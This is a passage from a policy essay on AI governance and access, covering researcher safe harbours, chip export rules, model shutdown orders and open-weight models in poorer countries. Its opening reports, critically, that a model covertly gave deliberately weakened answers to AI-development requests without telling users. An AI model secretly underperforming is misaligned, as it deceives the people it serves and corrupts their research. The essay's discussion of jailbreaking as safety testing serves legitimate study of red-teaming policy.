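Claude Fable 5 openly sent risky security and biology requests to a weaker model. But when users asked for help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, it answered with deliberately reduced effectiveness and without telling them. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

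That is three requests in 10,000, but a disproportionate share would have come from people who train and study models. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Jeremy Howard objected, much as he had in 2023, that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for others. After a day of criticism, Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible but did not remove them.

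Hiding the limits was worse for research than refusing requests. A scientist who gets a refusal can switch to another tool or report the refusal as a result, but one who gets a deliberately poor answer may conclude that the model can't do the task, or may build an experiment on bad code. Even visible limits raise the competition question, because they cover the requests a rival developer would make. Anthropic has a safety reason for them, since it regards automated AI research as a danger, but the limits would look much the same if the company only wanted to slow its rivals.

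### Permission to test

Companies' terms of service can stop researchers from testing a model that anyone can buy. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven developers. The terms commonly prohibited methods that safety researchers use, such as *jailbreaking*, or getting a model to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced other people's work. Such suspensions can cost a user hundreds of dollars in lost fees. Only three of the seven developers showed any sign of an appeals process.

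Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow rules such as reporting flaws promptly and protecting users' privacy. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it also promises not to suspend their accounts, or at least to reinstate them after an independent review. To keep criminals out, a company could let universities or NAIRR approve researchers, and each institution would be responsible for misuse of its own account.

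Their evidence on how much research the terms prevented comes from informal conversations among colleagues. They acknowledge that it leaves out people who were put off entirely, so it may understate the problem. Their safeguard against abuse is stronger for some dangers than others. A company can check afterwards whether someone who tested a model for racist output followed the rules. But checking afterwards would be too late if someone extracted instructions for making a pathogen, so a company could reasonably insist on approving that work in advance.

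OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft, but the scope of the protection remained unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that more than 350 researchers and advocates then signed an open letter asking for such protection. A year later, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), who also wrote the Stanford brief, found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

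In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people for finding security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith testing, to relax some of its terms, and to support researchers if third parties make claims against them. Adoption is optional, and the announcement names no company that has adopted it. It lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but that doesn't mean Anthropic has adopted the framework.

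Progress has come mainly through exceptions that each company defines. Anthropic's verification program adjusts only its cybersecurity safeguards, so it doesn't cover a biologist testing whether Claude would help a terrorist. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by using open-weight models, because a laboratory that runs a model on its own computers has no account to lose. Longpre and colleagues noticed that research was already concentrated on Meta's Llama models, partly for this reason. A law that reduced the supply of strong open models would therefore make the companies' terms of service matter more.

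### Whether safety rules help researchers

Safety advocates can answer that their rules give outsiders work and information. Amodei's June proposal would require each frontier developer to have at least one qualified independent evaluator publish a review of its tests and risk reports. He also asks governments and industry to ensure that evaluators have funding and enough access to the models. A legal right to examine a model would be a large gain for an academic whose account the company can close without explanation.

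The gain depends on who counts as a qualified reviewer. A few dozen covered developers might need only a few dozen reviews a year, and a handful of specialist firms could do them all. Government testing shows how money can reach some researchers and not others. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, reported that Britain's institute had about £100 million and had hired dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million. Both had close relations with the companies, which helped them do their work but led some analysts to question their impartiality. Scientists who joined the institutes gained access that their former university colleagues still lacked.

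Disclosure helps more people, since anyone can read a published report. Critics learned of Fable 5's hidden limits from a paragraph in Anthropic's 319-page safety document and forced a change within about a day. Anthropic was publishing such documents before any law required them, so the law isn't solely responsible for this disclosure, but a legal duty would bind less willing companies. Reading a report is still a poor substitute for testing the model. Longpre and colleagues found that outsiders mostly could not reproduce the results companies reported from their own tests.

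The laws passed so far look like a small net gain for a typical university laboratory. California and New York require disclosure and take almost nothing from researchers who don't train frontier models. The losses have come mostly from companies' own safety policies and from the government's June order, so repealing the two state laws would restore very little access.

### Counting the losses and gains

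Companies with access programs hold the most useful records. Anthropic and OpenAI could publish how many independent researchers, universities and businesses applied, how many received each level of access, and how long they waited. Figures for account suspensions, appeals and reinstatements would show how often people lose access because of their testing. If academics with good credentials were refused much more often than companies, the difference would be hard to explain by the danger of the model.

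The figures to ask NAIRR for are the chip-hours delivered per project and the requests it turned down, because the number of users could rise while each user's share shrinks.

The effect on software could be measured more directly. Researchers could compare projects that received early help from Mythos with similar projects that did not, counting the serious flaws repaired, attacks suffered and volunteer hours spent. Anthropic chose the most important projects first, so the comparison would have to match projects by size and prior testing.

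Published findings would be the best test of the rules. Someone could count the serious flaws that outsiders reported in each leading model, note whether the finder needed the company's approval, and see whether the number rises after a law begins to require independent evaluation. The count should separate paid evaluators from people with no contract. If paid evaluators publish more while those without contracts publish less, the rules may have moved the work from universities to contractors without increasing scrutiny.

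## What countries without leading AI companies lose

Export rules can exclude everyone in a country, whereas an access program might leave out a single university. A country without a leading AI company can lose computing power, the use of other countries' best models, and a say in the rules. How much each loss matters depends on how rich the country is. Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates can afford tens of thousands of advanced chips, so American limits on sales can reduce how many they get. Most African countries couldn't buy that many even without limits, and they rely more on models that others release for free.

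### Where the computers are

The United States and China together hold 90 percent of the world's computing power, according to Epoch AI figures that Nolan cites. Oxford researchers found large data centres built for AI in only 32 countries, *The New York Times* reported in June 2025. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations used for AI work.

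*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) sorts countries by the chips in their public cloud data centres. Some countries host the newest chips, which suit training. Others host only older chips, better suited to running a finished model, and a "compute desert" has neither. A government can inspect a training run more easily if it takes place on its territory, so this classification also shows which governments could enforce a rule about training. The paper leaves out private and national supercomputers, so it understates the computing capacity of some countries.

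Money and electricity explain much of this. In a 2024 survey by Zindi, an African network of data scientists, only about 5 percent of African AI practitioners had the computing power they needed. Cassava Technologies, a company with data centres in several African countries, announced in 2025 that it would install 3,000 advanced chips in South Africa and eventually about 12,000 across five countries, far fewer than a single leading American company buys in a year.

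### The three tiers of January 2025

The Biden administration released the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, and companies had until 15 May to comply. Earlier rules had restricted sales of advanced chips to China and some other countries, but this one covered the whole world. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains that officials could not police every route chips might take to China, so they tried to reduce the surplus of computing power that could leak there.

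The rule sorted countries into three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Advanced chips | Weights of the most powerful closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies | No limit | Free to move, under security standards |
| 2 | About 150 others, including India, Indonesia, Brazil and Switzerland | Small orders free; larger ones under caps or by special approval | Licence required, with refusal expected |
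| 3 | About two dozen, including China and Russia | Existing strict controls | Barred |

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) lists the 18 allies, which include 10 of the European Union's 27 members but no country in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under American arms embargoes. Those countries included China, but also Haiti and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which were under embargo for reasons unrelated to AI.

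The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the limits for the middle tier. A buyer could order up to about 1,700 advanced chips without a licence, an allowance that was yearly according to Morrison Foerster's summary. Beyond that, buyers without special status shared a cap of 50,000 chips per country. A government that aligned its export controls with Washington's could double the cap. A company headquartered in the middle tier could get up to 320,000 chips over two years if it met strict security standards.

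These limits would have affected countries very differently. On the earlier assumption that a chip performs 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 1,700 chips would take about seven and a half months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold. The full cap of 50,000 chips would take about 11 weeks to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but more than two years to reach the 10²⁷ FLOP that David Sacks attributes to today's leading models. The cap therefore left room for hospitals, universities and a respectable national model, but little for a frontier model.

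The 50,000-chip cap would soon have limited India, since a government scheme had gathered more than 38,000 processors of various kinds by late 2025. Most poor countries would never have come near it. Cassava's 3,000 chips in South Africa were far below the cap but above the free allowance, so a project of that size would have needed approval.

The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but did not restrict open weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so the limit would rise as open models improved. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that no existing model met the threshold. The rule therefore did not cut off developers in Nairobi or São Paulo from the models they usually use, but it would have made middle-tier countries more dependent on renting closed models from data centres elsewhere.

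### Who wanted the rule

Anthropic supported the rule but asked for part of it to be stricter. Its *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) argued that the government should lower the 1,700-chip allowance, worth about $40 million, because smugglers could make repeated purchases just under it. Anthropic also wanted middle-tier countries with secure data centres to get more chips through agreements between governments.

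A lower allowance might have reduced smuggling, which is a security problem, though some universities and hospitals would have needed licences. But Anthropic also praised the caps for a commercial effect that countries in the middle tier could hardly read as a safety argument. Countries that wanted a great deal of modern computing would have to invest in American infrastructure, built "in America by American firms".

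Microsoft opposed the tiers. The National (2025) reported that Brad Smith, who had endorsed licences for AI models in 2023, objected to placing so many friendly countries in the second tier, including Poland, Greece, Singapore, India, Israel and Saudi Arabia. He warned that the caps would push them towards Chinese suppliers, and Semafor's *Microsoft calls for US loosening of semiconductor export curbs* (2025) quotes his claim that Beijing was already telling countries they "can't rely on the US". Microsoft rents out computing in many of the countries he named, while Anthropic mostly rents the computing it uses. Each company's position fits its business, but that doesn't make either argument wrong.

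Chip industry executives and officials in the European Union also objected. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* called the middle-tier limits "byzantine" and warned that the US government would create a worldwide shortage of computing power.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". It promised a replacement. That week President Trump visited the Gulf, where American companies and Gulf governments announced very large AI data centres.

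The withdrawal clearly benefited the Gulf states, which have money and energy to bargain with. It may have helped poorer countries less than it seemed to. A published cap gave Senegal the same allowance as Saudi Arabia, but Senegal would do much worse under individual deals if chips became scarce.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The replacement rule took 18 months and came into effect on 19 November 2026. It addresses a gap in the older controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips but not from renting them in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as preventing companies from using remote access to get around existing restrictions.

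An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies from China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 chips by the conversion used in 2025. Data centres linked into one network count together. The rule still applies after the chips are sold, so an operator in Malaysia that adds a large Chinese customer years after buying them may need a licence too. Operators already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get one.

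Cloud companies in other countries take on more paperwork, since they have to find out who ultimately owns each large customer. A small operator in Jakarta may also lose its Chinese customers, who could be a large share of its business.

Another provision now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, even if no Chinese company is involved. The government cited the danger that the chips would be diverted. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. So if a qualifying American cloud company and a Brazilian start-up order the same chips for use in São Paulo, only the start-up's order needs a licence.

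A plausible security reason for the difference is that American officials can fine or prosecute a company headquartered in the United States much more easily than a Malaysian shell company that vanishes after one shipment. But the test is nationality, as in Pennsylvania's law against immigrants' guns, so even an honest local company fails it. Washington could reduce the unfairness by offering the same exemption to local buyers that accept inspections, as the 2025 rule partly did through its special status for secure companies.

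The new rule formally cancels most of the Diffusion Rule, including its category for closed model weights. Most of the 150 middle-tier countries are therefore better off than they would have been under the caps, but the five named ones are worse off than they were in October. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

### When another government can switch off the model

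The order that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed that the US government could cut foreigners off from a model without any rule about weights. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a letter, received on 12 June, that covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the concern was a way around Fable 5's safeguards. After reviewing what it thought was the underlying report, the company said other public models could find the same simple flaws.

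Anthropic also repeated that it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process grounded in technical facts. Customers abroad had the most to gain from such a process, because a bank in Warsaw, unlike an American company, had no representatives in Congress to complain to.

Within days, Aidan Gomez of Cohere told Nolan, "You can absolutely just have access revoked." Gomez (2026), in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, proposes testing whether a country really controls its AI by asking whether it can adapt the model, decide when updates happen, shut outside companies out of its data, and keep the system running if the supplier withdrew. A data centre inside the country fails if a foreign company still controls the system. Gomez sells systems that pass these tests, but the tests are sensible and a government could apply them to Cohere.

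His remedy suits rich countries. He admits that most governments will never own every part of an AI system, and wants democracies to pool their money behind a few "champions". His example is Cohere's deal to buy the German company Aleph Alpha, which came two months after Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI. The combined company would be worth about $20 billion. A country outside such an alliance would depend on a Canadian and German supplier instead of an American one. That is probably an improvement, since the country would have two possible suppliers rather than one.

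Governments also competed for models that companies had never released to the public. The European Union's institutions fared unevenly:

- OpenAI gave the European Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic declined a meeting with European parliamentarians and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a Commission spokesman who said that from August, when its enforcement powers began, it would make sure to get access to Mythos if needed.
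- On 1 June Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted program for defenders.
- By 19 June ENISA had lost access because of the American order. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept theirs.
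- A week later Washington let Anthropic supply the model again, to some "trusted" American firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

Britain did better than most countries. Its AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, so Britain had something the company needed. The United Arab Emirates was asking for a similar role. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios that he wanted "trusted partners" included so that countries could apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed" (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026). A week earlier, the EU and several European governments had joined an American effort to secure the AI supply chain, even as the White House restricted their access to frontier models.

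All of these governments had money, expertise or a large market to offer, and none of them was African or Latin American. A health ministry in a poor country runs software with the same flaws as everyone else's, but it has no obvious way to get early help finding them, though it does benefit from repairs to the open-source programs it shares with the rest of the world.

### How much gets built on open weights

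An open-weight model passes Gomez's last test, because nobody can switch off a copy on the user's own machine. Starting from one also saves most of the cost of training. *Sabiá* (Pires, Abonizio and colleagues, 2023) describes Brazilian models made by further training two open models, GPT-J and Meta's LLaMA, in Portuguese. This took 3 percent or less of the original computing budget, and the new models beat the originals on most Portuguese tests.

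Others have used the same method. Latam-GPT, a regional model led by Chile's national AI centre, builds on Llama, and news reports in February 2026 put its budget at about $550,000. In Kenya, the nonprofit Jacaranda Health adapted a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to answer questions from pregnant women and new mothers in Swahili. The Indian company Sarvam built a 24-billion-parameter model for Indian languages from a model by the French company Mistral.

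Developers can also train models from scratch, but the results depend on money. South Africa's Lelapa AI did so for five African languages and produced a model with 0.4 billion parameters, much smaller than Jacaranda's. Sarvam has since trained its own models of 30 and 105 billion parameters with help from India's public computing scheme. India may therefore be able to stop depending on foreign weights, which would be much harder for Kenya and Chile.

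These examples don't give a share for any region, because downloads seldom show who uses a model or why. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek, the Chinese open-weight model and its free app, two to four times as much as people elsewhere. That measures ordinary use more than software development, and Microsoft competes with DeepSeek. Still, it suggests that an American ban on Chinese open models, like the one officials discussed in July, would matter in Africa mainly if it led Chinese companies to publish less, since Kenyans could still legally download the files.

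A cap on the abilities of open models would eventually affect these projects more than American start-ups, because the projects have less money to pay for closed models.

### Who takes part in writing the rules

*Governing AI for Humanity*, a September 2024 report by a UN advisory body on AI, examined seven international initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's and G20's AI principles and the declarations from the summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul. Only Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven, and 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had joined none.

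Of the UN's 193 members, 118 (61 percent) had joined none of the seven AI governance initiatives sampled. This count slightly exaggerates their exclusion, because one of the seven was a G7 statement that no country outside the G7 could join, and the sample left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which all of UNESCO's members had adopted. Counting memberships also overstates the influence that joining brings. Germany and Italy belonged to all seven, and neither had any say in the order of 12 June.

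The UN General Assembly has since widened participation by creating a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue in August 2025. Every member state may take part in the dialogue, which covers only non-military AI, and the Assembly scheduled the first one for Geneva in July 2026. The panel has 40 experts, no more than two of whom may share a nationality. The Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel assesses evidence but can't prescribe policy, and neither body can make a company or government do anything.

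India held the latest in the series of AI summits in New Delhi that same month, the first in the Global South. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration, which gave much more attention to spreading AI's benefits than the Bletchley declaration had. Its commitments are voluntary. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." If the UN repeated its count today and included New Delhi, far fewer than 118 countries would be outside every initiative, but the newly included countries would have no more control over chips or model access than before.

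The leading companies' own plans seldom give these countries a role. In the comparison by Pielemeier and colleagues, Meta's plan covers only cooperation between American laboratories and their government. Anthropic wants a global body that sets standards and can slow releases, and suggests a treaty with China modelled on the SALT agreements, which limited nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated those agreements without the other countries that would have suffered from a nuclear war.

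### The leverage of apparent bystanders

Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), researchers connected with the ILINA Program, which works on AI safety from Nairobi, dispute the idea that countries without leading AI companies have only a marginal role. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, they argue that India, Singapore, Brazil and some coalitions could be fairly consequential in preventing a catastrophe.

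Countries without leading AI companies might host the computers that train dangerous systems. India had deployed 18 machines under its national supercomputing programme, and foreign companies could train models in cloud data centres in several of these countries. Their workers supply the human ratings that developers use to shape a model's behaviour, and their engineers can modify powerful open models, possibly into dangerous ones. Their governments have also influenced earlier treaties, partly by how they described the problem. Developing countries insisted that public health mattered more than patents on medicines, and the argument that cutting carbon would hinder growth slowed agreement on climate. One concern is that governments might decide highly capable AI is essential for development and resist safety rules for that reason.

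Abungu and colleagues offer a strong reply to safety advocates who deal only with Washington, Brussels and Beijing, because a licence that covers three jurisdictions leaves a developer free to move to a fourth. Their argument takes the danger of catastrophe as given, so it is addressed to people who already accept that risk. They mostly ask how countries without leading AI companies could avoid becoming the weak link, rather than what those countries want in return.

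These countries also seem to have less leverage from computing than they did in 2023. Hosting a data centre gives a government influence only if it can decide what happens inside, and the November rule applies to American chips wherever they are. Malaysia can host a training run, but the US government can now require a licence because of who the customer is. Influence over treaties has held up better, as the vote on the UN panel suggests. If a future agreement on frontier training needs inspections in fifty countries, each of them will have something to trade for chips, access or a share of the benefits. They would do better to ask during the negotiation than afterwards, since northern hunters waited 87 years for the exemption that their bird treaty left out.

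### Whether the limits protect the people they exclude

Safety advocates can reply that these countries would suffer most if the rules failed. The COVID-19 pandemic supports this argument. By January 2022, about one person in ten in low-income countries had received a vaccine dose, while most people in rich countries had received two. Access to vaccines would probably be just as unequal in an engineered pandemic. A Ghanaian who never uses AI therefore has reason to want strict AI testing in California, and would benefit from it without having helped to write the law.

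Chip controls have a similar defence. If advanced computing lets a hostile state build better cyberweapons, chips diverted to it through Malaysia endanger people everywhere, and a delayed order in Kuala Lumpur is a minor harm by comparison.

The replies justify some limits much better than others. Testing a model before release protects a Ghanaian as much as an American and delays her access only briefly. A limit on the pathogen skills of open models would have little effect on the Kenyan health project, because a chatbot for new mothers doesn't need those skills. The case is weaker for a cap on chips that treats Switzerland as a smuggling risk, and for cutting off an EU agency whose job is defence. Protection that depends on another country's government also lasts only as long as that government chooses. Within 18 months, Washington wrote a worldwide rule, dropped it, blocked two models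 and then restored access for chosen American firms. The people abroad affected by these decisions had no vote on them.

### Evidence from the next year

The November rule offers a fairly clean test, because it singled out five countries on a known date. The Commerce Department could publish licence applications for those countries by the buyer's nationality, with waiting times and refusals. Researchers could compare hourly chip rental prices in Jakarta or São Paulo with those in similar cities outside the rule, before and after 19 November. If American-owned data centres in the five countries kept growing while local ones stalled, the exemption would have moved business to American companies.

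The benefit can be measured too, though less exactly. Analysts could estimate how much computing Chinese developers rented abroad before the rule and a year after it. A large fall would be a security gain to weigh against the delays in five countries. If Chinese customers moved to data centres with no American chips, or to countries that inspect less, the delays would have achieved very little.

AI companies could publish how many governments asked for early access to their models, which ones got it and what reason the companies gave the others. A developer survey in Africa, India and Latin America could ask which base model each product uses and what its makers would do if the next version never became available. The UN body could also record in its count which countries proposed changes to an international text and which of those changes made it into the final version.
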